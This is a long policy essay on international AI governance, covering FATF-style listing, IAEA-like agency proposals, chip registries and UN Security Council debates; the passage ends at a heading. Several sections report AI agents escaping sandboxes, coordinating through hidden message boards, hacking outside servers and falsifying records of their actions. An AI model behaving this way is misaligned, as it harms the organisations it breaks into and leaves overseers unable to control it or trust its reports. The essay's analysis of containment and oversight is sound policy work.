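FATF tells banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a country on its black list, which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. It doesn't ask for this for countries on its grey list, but banks and governments may react to that list anyway. The European Union added South Africa to its own list of high-risk countries in 2023, which obliged European banks to make extra checks. As Trager explains, a bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars, so banks often find it simpler to avoid such clients.

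The best-known estimate of the cost comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold that covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Grey-listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investors, so Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to select control variables from a long list of candidates. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, with significant declines in direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank lending.

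The method can adjust only for measured factors. If investors were already leaving because they distrusted a government, the estimate may include some departures that the listing did not cause. A 2016 study of payment messages between banks, by Collin, Cook and Soramäki, found a narrower effect. The number of payments that listed countries received fell by up to 10%, while the number they sent did not change. For South Africa, 7.6% of GDP would be about $30 billion, but its Treasury predicted in 2023 that the listing would have a limited impact because the remaining problems were not mainly in its banks. Grey-listing probably hurts, but a country's loss depends on how much foreign banks already trust its financial system.

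FATF treats powerful members somewhat differently than other countries. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but it never put the country on its grey list. An AI body that works by listing states would need a convincing answer to this problem.

### Proposals for an AI agency

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies the auditing model to AI, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) follows the nuclear model more closely, with an International AI Agency and a separate agreement on chips. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the AI summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, a comparison he had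 also made in the 2023 proposal with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

The next call came in October 2026, in an open letter signed by 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter at length. Trager's article followed in December.

| Proposal | What it would measure | Who would check | What a failing state would lose |
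|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | National regulation of civilian AI | An International AI Organization | Its certificate, and with it trade in AI products and specialised hardware |
| Belfield, 2024 | Large training runs, data centres and chips | National regulators, monitored by an International AI Agency | Imports of the most advanced chips |
| Altman, February 2026 | Not specified | A body like the IAEA | Not specified |
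| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Containment of models that can hack, and failures of containment | Organisations report to an international body | Nothing specified; incidents eventually become public |
| Trager, December 2026 | National rules on dangerous models, outside testing and AI that improves itself | A standards body, with data from developers and computing providers | AI imports, chips, cloud services and chipmaking equipment |

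Altman's 2026 remark is hard to assess because it gives so little detail. The more specific 2023 version described an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some threshold of capability or computing power. It suggested that the authority could track computing and energy use, but left open what would happen to a state that refused to comply. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the search for a single global institution had faded within a year, though the 2026 remark shows that the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency survived.

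It is easiest to imagine governments adopting Trager's proposal soon, because it needs only a summit or ministerial declaration. Members would agree on public standards, which could prohibit models that pose serious biological risks and require companies to accept third-party monitoring and safety tests. States would also have to ensure that when AI develops the next generation of AI with little human involvement, the process is strictly supervised and someone can stop it.

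Reviewers would then read each country's laws. As Trager points out, nobody has to send an inspector to California to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. But reading laws is the easier half of what FATF does. The harder half is checking whether they work in practice, since companies may never file the reports a statute requires. Trager's answer, according to Actualno's Bulgarian summary of the article, *„Сив списък“ за AI като при прането на пари* (2026), is to have the firms that rent out servers and chips analyse activity on their systems and report violations, much as banks report suspicious payments. Because the same duty would apply in every member state, providers would worry less about losing customers to a laxer competitor. This works less well where the developer owns the data centre, since it would be reporting on itself.

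Another FATF-style proposal, from the American think tank SCSP, would give companies votes. States together would have twice the voting share of non-state members, and each state's share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it had. This would bring technical knowledge to the body's decisions but also let the companies help write the rules for their own regulators.

### The scientists' letter

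The October letter deals with a narrower problem. In 2026 more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents broke out of their sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing software. They coordinated through hidden message boards and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn* (2026) adds that models from Anthropic and Google each hacked three outside organisations, and one from Meta hacked another company.

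The signatories want developers to start by air-gapping models that can hack, cutting them off from outside networks. An international body would then standardise safer ways to give the models wider access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record and eventually publish them.

A registry of AI failures would resemble accident reporting more than safeguards. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. In aviation, ICAO's standards call for an investigation of every serious accident to prevent the next one, not to assign blame. An AI registry would give a scientific panel better evidence, but its value would depend on the quality of the reporting. According to Trager, OpenAI's agents falsified records of what they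 had done, so a company may not know that it has something to report.

Some dispute the need for a new body. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, considers the EU's AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems. But the Act mainly covers models offered in the European market, whereas the OpenAI agents were experimental. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' call. He has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. Containment standards would be useful even if he is right, because they are meant to address engineering failures.

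### Is there anything to count?

The nuclear model depends on a material that is hard to make, easy to detect and necessary for the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, along with the objections to doing so. Critics point out that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology. It is also digital and hard to detect, its development is fast and difficult to predict, private companies do much of the research, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

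Belfield argues that training the largest models takes a huge data centre and a steady supply of the newest chips, so an agency could concentrate on five to ten companies. The AI chip supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield would give every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, trace its ownership and audit a random sample of chips.

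Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they come in whole units and an agency can count them without allowing for a 1% measurement error. However, a registry has to start with accurate records, and some chips get past existing export controls. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

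The larger difficulty is that an inspector who knows where a chip is still knows little about how it is being used. The same processor can run a weather forecast or train a model that finds software vulnerabilities. Every chip that ran OpenAI's escaped agents could have been registered and housed in a declared data centre. Nuclear-style accounting would have found nothing wrong, because it detects diversion and nobody had diverted anything.

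The amount of computing that matters also changes. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as today, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Belfield discusses extra scrutiny for training runs above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold four years later with one sixty-fourth of the computing, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is supposed to rise so that it catches only the few largest models. This keeps the agency's workload manageable, but capabilities that alarmed inspectors a few years earlier would fall below the threshold just as more people could afford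 them.

A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without anything going missing from the inventory. Belfield accepts that the whole approach would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread across many sites reduced the need for concentrated computing. Chip accounting is therefore most useful for discovering who might be training the next very large model, but someone still has to test whether that model is safe.

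Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, noting that many of the works reviewed use nuclear history as a warning, which doesn't require the technologies to be alike. For example, in 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. China or India could take a similar view of a chip agreement that froze the present distribution of computing power. Such warnings can help governments see what to avoid, but they are less useful for designing an inspection.

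### Trade secrets

A safety inspector may see things a competitor would pay for. The IAEA handles this partly through confidentiality rules and managed access, which lets a state shroud equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. A state can also refuse particular inspectors.

AI developers have more to lose from a single leak, since a model's weights or a description of a training method can fit on a small drive. Some checks reveal little, such as one Belfield describes in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly selected chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run may fail to answer in time, and the auditor then learns that the chip is in use but learns nothing about the computation. A safety evaluation reveals much more, because testers need access to the model and perhaps to its weights.

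AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* discusses opening AI companies to auditors from rival nations, and argues that this might not leak much more information than already gets out. Companies have little reason to accept that argument until someone can show how much they are losing now. Auditing governments instead of companies avoids most of the problem, because each developer shows its secrets only to its own country's regulator. But foreign governments must then trust that regulator, and many won't trust an American or Chinese one.

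### How quickly could an agency act?

Belfield expects the full set of institutions to take years or decades. Trager thinks a standards body could exist within months. FATF's history partly supports this, since FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

Writing a standard takes less time than getting countries to meet it. South Africa's case took about six years from the evaluators' visit to its removal from the list. At the pace the Panel reported, AI agents' capacity on software tasks would double ten to eighteen times in that period. An AI agency could shorten its audits, since few countries have companies that build the most capable models. It could also require immediate reports of serious incidents and suspend a certificate while it investigated. Even so, a review of national law would probably be too slow to stop a particular release,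 so a national regulator that already had the power to stop it would have to make that decision.

### States that stay outside

An agency can inspect only where a state has consented. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

FATF gets around this because even a country that rejects its standards usually needs foreign banks, and every major financial centre is a member. Trager would use the AI supply chain in the same way. The Netherlands could refuse to sell lithography machines to a listed country, Germany could withhold optical equipment, and South Korea could withhold memory systems. Members that met the standards would get easier access to advanced models and computing power. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal by Gordon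 LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to require testing before release and independent audits as conditions of entry to their combined markets.

The pressure would work best on countries that buy AI and the equipment to make it, and less well on the United States and China. Trager argues that a body without those two would still be worth having, because their companies want customers in Europe, India and the Gulf and need parts from Asia. But Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to threaten one of their most important customers, and all four depend on the United States for their security. They might well threaten a small country with a lax regulator, but they would be much less willing to threaten the United States.

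Trager would bring both powers in by giving them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, though they would still have to meet the standards. If listing a failing state also required consensus, either power could block its own listing. Trager concedes that without chip tracking and on-site inspections, such a body could not match nuclear verification or stop a secret government programme.

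## What can the Security Council and other security forums do about AI?

When a state refuses to cooperate with nuclear inspectors, the inspectors' agency can refer the case to the UN Security Council. AI has no equivalent. People who want one usually start from the powers the Council has that a panel or an agency lacks.

The Security Council can bind every UN member at once, without waiting for states to ratify a treaty. In 2004, for example, it adopted resolution 1540, which obliges all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A treaty with the same content would probably have taken years to negotiate, and the governments with the weakest controls could have refused to sign it. The Council can also back its orders with sanctions.

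Security forums attract people who can make decisions. South Korea's president chaired the Council's 2025 debate on AI, and the presidents of Poland, Slovenia and Somalia and the prime minister of Greece spoke, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The Council can also meet at short notice, because the UN Charter requires its members to keep a representative at headquarters at all times. Meeting quickly may become more useful as cyberattacks get faster. A Microsoft executive told the Council in November 2026 that attackers can now turn a newly found software flaw into a working attack in less than 24 hours, as reported in IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026).

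The Council is also small, and the United States and China already have permanent seats, whereas the founders of a new agency would have to persuade both countries to join.

### When is an AI risk a threat to the peace?

Before the Council could impose sanctions over AI, it would have to make a finding under Article 39, most likely that there was a threat to the peace. The Charter doesn't define that term. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, explains that the Charter deals with effects, whatever technology causes them, and that the determination is mainly political, not legal. In practice, the Council can find a threat to the peace whenever at least nine members vote to do so and no permanent member votes against it.

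In 2014 the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although it involved no armed attack and nobody had started it on purpose. This precedent suggests that if people lost control of an AI agent, the Council could act without first proving who was to blame. The Council was more cautious in 2020, when it described the COVID-19 pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace and security. That phrase comes from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement, and using it doesn't allow the Council to impose sanctions.

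Any UN member state or the Secretary-General can bring an AI case to the Security Council, probably by letter. Nine Council members can put it on the agenda. A permanent member cannot veto that decision but can veto a formal investigation.

Members would then have to agree on what the threat was. It could be an event, such as an AI agent spreading through hospital networks in several countries, or a particular group using a model to design a pathogen. It could also be a category of conduct, such as non-state groups using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, which is closest to resolution 1540. A model that has done no harm but shows alarming capabilities in a safety test would be a harder case. Resolution 1540 was also preventive, but the danger of weapons such as nerve gas was already widely accepted by 2004.

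Finally, the Council would choose its measures. Article 41 lists the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which some lawyers read as covering digital networks. On that reading, the Council could order states to disconnect a data centre, as well as to freeze a company's assets or stop shipments of chips. According to Security Council Report, some also argue that Article 42, which refers to air, sea and land forces, could cover forcible action by cyber means. But each government would have to enforce the orders against companies on its own territory. If the developer is American or Chinese, the Council would depend on a government that could have vetoed the order.

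A determination doesn't guarantee strong action either. The Ebola resolution mostly made requests, such as for governments to lift travel restrictions and send help. The COVID-19 resolution came more than three months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention that organisation.

### Four meetings on AI

Britain held the Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used it to support a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the permanent members' response was muted, according to the Organization for World Peace's *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*.

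The United States convened the second meeting on 19 December 2024. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's delegate, Kariuki, praised American leadership on AI governance and thanked the two outside briefers, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. UN News' *Humanity’s fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024) reports that Guterres again called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and asked the Council to lead by example in preventing a destabilising militarisation of AI.

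South Korea organised the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, and invited governments to consider what the Council's role should be. They gave very different answers. Poland's president wanted the Council to take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. Slovenia suggested regular briefings. Russia said the Council would duplicate work done elsewhere, and the United States, under a new administration, rejected centralised control by international bodies. Speakers also raised disinformation, peacekeeping, jobs and unequal internet access. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concluded that the Council would need a narrower focus to do more on AI.

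France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026 and convened a meeting on the risks of frontier AI on the 23rd, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Some of those risks had already materialized. The UN's scientific panel had just published an account of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database.

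France argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for peace or for harm. This was a cautious argument, because the Council already deals with weapons of these kinds and members could accept it without agreeing that AI is dangerous in itself. However, the argument covers misuse much better than an AI agent that escapes by accident.

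Four outsiders briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Panel, told members they faced a threat that none of them would choose and none could contain alone, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions by themselves. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that Altman named loss of control and concentration of power as two ways things could go badly wrong.

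Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagreed with part of this. He thought unequal access to powerful AI was more dangerous than powerful AI itself, and warned against making decisions out of fear. His company had used a Chinese model to help fight off the American agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that misuse and loss of control were serious enough for the Council, and not only for ministries of economy or technology. dpa-AFX (2026) reports three suggestions from his speech:

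1. "Narrow" agreements that all governments could accept, for example one prohibiting the use of AI to make biological weapons.
2. Evaluation systems that keep pace with AI development.
3. Common global standards for testing models for the risks of misuse and loss of control.

Of the three suggestions, only the first, on biological weapons, is an obvious job for the Council. An international convention has prohibited these weapons since 1975, and resolution 1540 also requires governments to keep them from terrorists. A new resolution could add that governments must require AI developers to have safeguards against helping anyone make them. The Council has no laboratory or testers and couldn't write the standards needed for the other two suggestions, so that work would fall to a technical agency or the network of national AI institutes. Council members could endorse the resulting standards.

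Governments then gave their views. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The United States warned against any drift towards global governance, and China called for closer cooperation. Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

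### What came out of the meetings

The 2026 meeting led to no international agreement or common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. None of the three earlier meetings led to a resolution on AI either. The nearest thing to a common position is a statement on science and technology that Switzerland drafted and the whole Council approved in October 2024. It says the Council should pay more systematic attention to scientific developments that affect peace and security. Attempts to follow it up with analytical reports from the Secretary-General failed.

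The Security Council has no separate agenda item for AI, and nobody has to report to it on the subject at fixed intervals, so a meeting usually depends on an interested member. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings specifically about technology between 2016 and 2025. Nearly two thirds used the "Arria formula", an informal format in which members can hear from experts but can't adopt anything.

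Latvia and Greece, both elected members of the Council, initiated an informal expert group on technology, peace and security on 23 October 2026, according to Standart's *Русия среща нов противник начело на Съвета за сигурност*. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March. It first met on 18 November (UN News, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). The group could keep the Council's attention on the subject when the presidency changes, but it can't make decisions for the Council. Latvia's ambassador said that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this was the UN General Assembly's task, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

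The Council has found it easier to act on technology when the technology is part of a problem that members already accept. In October 2026 all fifteen members voted for resolution 2832, a Greek text on armed groups that use social media, gaming platforms and encrypted messages to recruit and abuse children. Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that more than 90 countries co-sponsored it. Greece's ambassador stressed that the aim was to protect children, not to regulate the technical side of digital content. Terrorists' use of AI also comes up in the Council's regular discussions of the Islamic State group, and members don't argue about whether AI belongs there.

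### Aware but Unwired

Two weeks before the French meeting, a research centre at New York University published a study of the Council's difficulties with AI, Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. It identifies five gaps:

1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
2. It doesn't consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
3. Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled risks.
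4. The Council has not worked out what AI means for determinations under Article 39.
5. It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation, peace operations and monitoring sanctions.

The third gap is partly an old problem from cyber security. Investigators may trace an attack to a particular computer without learning who ordered it. Even if they identify the attacker, they have to show that a government directed, paid for or knowingly tolerated the attack. With AI agents, it is also possible that nobody ordered the attack.

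A dedicated AI body or agenda item would need agreement among the permanent members, and the study finds that they don't agree. It therefore recommends adapting what already exists. The Council could hold recurring briefings on AI, include AI in its analysis of each conflict, and have its existing experts look for violations that involve technology. It could also clarify when AI-enabled activity would count as a threat to the peace.

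This advice is sensible for AI used in wars that the Council already monitors. If a militia uses AI to choose targets, the experts monitoring sanctions in that country can report it the next month. The advice helps much less with frontier AI, because the companies that build the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China, and the Council has no country file on either. If an accident happened at an AI laboratory in California, members would have to rely on general briefings or Article 39.

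### The General Assembly's process on military AI

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. The resolution is based on the principle that international law applies to military AI systems from design to disposal. In a 2025 report, Secretary-General Guterres urged governments to begin a dedicated process open to all states. The Assembly has since set up recurring discussions on the subject.

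General Assembly resolutions can address military AI, which the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue are not allowed to cover. Every member state can vote on them, and none has a veto. When a veto has blocked the Security Council from acting, the Assembly can even recommend collective measures, including force, under its 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure. But states can ignore its recommendations, and those with the most advanced weapons have the most reason to do so.

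In the long dispute over autonomous weapons, as usually happens, outvoting the opponents didn't make them negotiate. Since 2024 a group of government experts in Geneva has been trying to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an agreement. In October 2026, 163 states supported an Assembly resolution in New York calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). In November about 100 countries tried to open talks on a binding agreement at a conference in Geneva, but failed.

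### A smaller council of AI powers

Some people would leave the UN aside and start with the countries that build advanced AI. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison wanted the American and Chinese leaders to begin with private talks, much as the Cold War superpowers did on nuclear weapons. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman also wanted the United States and China to negotiate limits directly, but as one of three overlapping arrangements, alongside a scientific body and a board of national officials and experts to manage disruptions. Trager's proposed standards body, which would give both powers permanent seats in its core group, takes a similar approach.

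Governments in such a group could carry out what they agreed to without waiting for the other 191 UN members. In November 2024, for instance, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed, without needing a UN resolution, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September 2026.

Deciding who else should be a member is difficult. Two members are enough for a crisis hotline, but a chip agreement also needs the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and Beijing would not accept Taiwan's presence. Any list of members would also go out of date. If developers keep needing less computing power to reach a given level of performance, the group might have to admit new members every few years, which existing members rarely want to do.

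### Does the veto make the Council useless?

The two governments with the most advanced AI can each veto any binding measure against themselves, but the Council could still act on the many AI risks that come from somebody else. All the permanent members fear terrorists with biological weapons, which is why resolution 1540 passed unanimously. A veto also puts some political pressure on the state that casts it, because the General Assembly has met to debate every veto since 2022.

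The Security Council can fail to adopt even a resolution that every member should be able to support. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed one urging states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which a 1967 treaty already forbids. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it, arguing that a serious resolution would ban all weapons in space. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons could be vetoed in the same way, since it would also restate an existing prohibition and any permanent member could demand a broader one.

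Removing the veto isn't really an option either. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have removed it for states that broke the rules on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union objected to this, among other things. The United States and China would probably refuse to join an AI body that could punish them by majority vote. The Council is therefore most useful on AI when dealing with non-state groups and smaller countries, and nearly useless against a permanent member that has decided to take a risk with AI.

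### Expertise and unequal seats

Council members are diplomats, and most of their missions have nobody who could judge the quality of a safety test, but the Council can bring in people who could. It already has a directorate of counter-terrorism specialists, who visited seven countries in 2025 to assess their defences, and it appoints experts to monitor sanctions. The Global's *Science at the UNSC Report 2* (2024) argues that technical advice can also help diplomats find agreement by narrowing a broad topic to the points they already agree on.

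The September 2026 meeting worked a little like this. The Panel reported on the Hugging Face incident, and Bengio briefed Council members soon afterwards. But he did so only because France invited him, and no rule requires the Council to ask for the Panel's evidence or respond to it. A standing briefing after each Panel report would take little effort, and members could probably arrange it without a resolution.

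The Council's membership is harder to fix. The five permanent seats date from 1945. Russia has a veto although it has little advanced AI, while India, Japan and the Netherlands have no veto. No African state has a permanent seat, and at the 2025 debate Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". India's ambassador complained in November 2026 that countries of the global South are treated as mere consumers, with no say in how AI is developed or regulated.

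Elected members have done much of the Security Council's work on AI. South Korea, Latvia and Greece all used their presidencies to raise the subject. States outside the Council can speak at open debates, but they have no vote on resolutions that will bind them. That seems tolerable for a narrow ban on something almost everyone opposes, but it would be much harder to defend for rules on who may train large models. A council of AI powers would be even less representative than the Security Council.

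### Does talk of survival feed rivalry?

The last objection is to the security framing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that merely describing AI development as a race could discourage governments from cooperating and tempt them to cut corners on safety. Officials who hear that AI decides which nations survive may conclude that their own country needs more of it.

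Supporters of the Council want to present AI as a danger to everyone. Buzan and Wæver, in *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations* (2009), called framing threats on this scale "macrosecuritization". They noted that states easily portray each other as threats, but that it is harder to find an audience for claims about threats to all humanity.

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, examined why in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. Humanity has no government that can take emergency measures on its behalf, so such measures depend on agreement among the great powers. When those powers are rivals, each tends to judge a shared danger by what it means for its own security, and this national view usually prevails over concern for humanity as a whole.

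The atomic bomb is the classic case. Leaders in the United States and the Soviet Union could believe that it threatened humanity and still decide that they had to have it. In 1945 and 1946, scientists and statesmen on both sides of the Atlantic described it as a danger to civilisation. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Soviet scientists were meanwhile building their own, which they tested in 1949.

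At the Security Council's meeting in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio described a danger that no country could contain alone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of the United States as the world's leader in frontier "superintelligence", the administration's new word for AI.

Such attempts don't always fail. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, during the Cold War, though the Soviet Union went on to cheat on a large scale. It helped that the United States had already given up its own, partly because it saw little military use for them. Great powers agree more easily when they think they are giving up little, so the ban is a discouraging precedent for limits on the most capable AI.

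Avoiding the word "security" wouldn't end the rivalry, though, since armed forces are already buying AI. Rivals also need somewhere to talk. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and remained enemies for decades. A government that brings AI to a security forum can still choose how to describe the danger. A resolution about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen would address a threat to both the United States and China, while one about the first country to build superintelligence would encourage each to see the other as the threat.

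## Does the venue change which AI risks get attention?

A minister who wants the Security Council to discuss AI has to describe it as a threat to peace. At a development conference, the same minister would do better to talk about poor countries' lack of computing power. Over many meetings, choices like these could affect which dangers governments study and pay to reduce. Some AI venues do concentrate on different risks, but it is hard to show that the venue is the reason.

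### Image and venue

The idea that venues matter in this way comes largely from research on American politics. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguished an issue's venue (the institution with authority over it) from its image (the facts and feelings through which people understand it). They argued that each shapes the other.

Civilian nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s most Americans associated it with cheap electricity and progress, and a small group of officials, companies and members of Congress controlled it. Opponents began to describe it as a danger to health and the environment, which gave courts, state regulators and other congressional committees a reason to take it up. Those bodies heard from more critics, whose testimony made the industry's image worse and drew in still more bodies. By 1977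 Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and the joint committee that oversaw the commission.

Unlike committees of Congress, most international bodies have largely the same members, so a government that dislikes how an issue is framed in one venue can usually resist that framing in the next. But governments rarely send the same people to every venue, and the people they send work under different rules, so the choice of venue may still have some effect on which AI risks get attention.

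### Five ways a venue could filter risks

A venue could filter risks through its mandate, the people who attend, their expertise, its decision rule and its host's priorities.

A venue's mandate rules out some subjects. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, keeps a list of the UN system's work on AI, and most entries match each body's usual work. The International Labour Organization has published on AI and employment, and the Food and Agriculture Organization on AI and farming. The Human Rights Council has received studies on privacy, women's rights and cultural rights. An AI agent that escapes during a company's test doesn't clearly fall within any of these bodies' mandates.

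Attendance matters because people tend to raise the problems they live with. In July 2026, the Global Dialogue and the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency runs, took place in Geneva in the same week. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a humanitarian officer at the campaign group Access Now who attended. In the officer's view, people at the Dialogue sounded the alarm about AI's humanitarian effects, while those at the summit spent the week listening to what industry meant by "good". The UN also launched an AI for Good commission there, with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no academics or civil society groups. The commission's task was to expand access, build trust and narrow digital divides.

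Which official a government sends also affects which risks get attention. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at the OECD and UNESCO, points out in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee on bank supervision works because its members do roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, so a state may send a diplomat to one meeting on AI and a technology minister or a general to the next.

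Experts look for causes that their own field can explain. After an AI accident, a machine-learning researcher may first ask how the developer trained the model, and a lawyer may first ask whether the developer was negligent. Experts can also build their assumptions into technical standards, which few outsiders examine. Stokel-Walker notes that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading work at the telecommunications agency on a common system for testing models.

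A consensus rule lets one objector keep a risk out of the final text. A small change to the rule can help. Ramos describes how members of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block criticism of itself.

A host may choose a meeting's theme, its speakers and even which other event it is held alongside. The UN General Assembly paired the Dialogue's first session with the AI for Good summit and its second with a forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and similar matters. Both sessions are therefore tied to events about using AI for development.

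### The non-military clause

The most explicit limit on which risks any AI venue covers is in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, which founded the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Its preamble describes the activities of both as "limited to the non-military domain" and excludes any military use of AI.

Governments tightened this wording as they negotiated. The second revision of the draft mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact, the earlier agreement on which the resolution was based. The third revision, from 24 June 2025, added that the resolution itself did not touch military uses. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists this change among the main additions. The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July extended the limit to any later work by the Panel and the Dialogue, restricting what the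 Panel's 40 scientists could study.

The Panel follows this preamble, although a preamble normally explains a resolution without creating duties. The Panel describes its reports as covering AI in the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons, software that proposes targets and the use of AI in nuclear command.

The Assembly deals with these subjects elsewhere, and in December 2025 it adopted resolutions on military AI and on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. However, military AI has no scientific panel, so governments discuss it without the regular shared assessment they now get for civilian AI.

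The clause causes the most difficulty for risks that don't depend on who is using the model. Several companies whose models the Panel studies also sell to armed forces. If agents learn to hide their actions during training, armed forces have as much reason to worry as banks do. The Panel can report such a finding from a company's laboratory, and military officials can read the report, but the Panel can't examine how the same fault would affect a system that helps to choose targets.

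### What 1,500 submissions asked for

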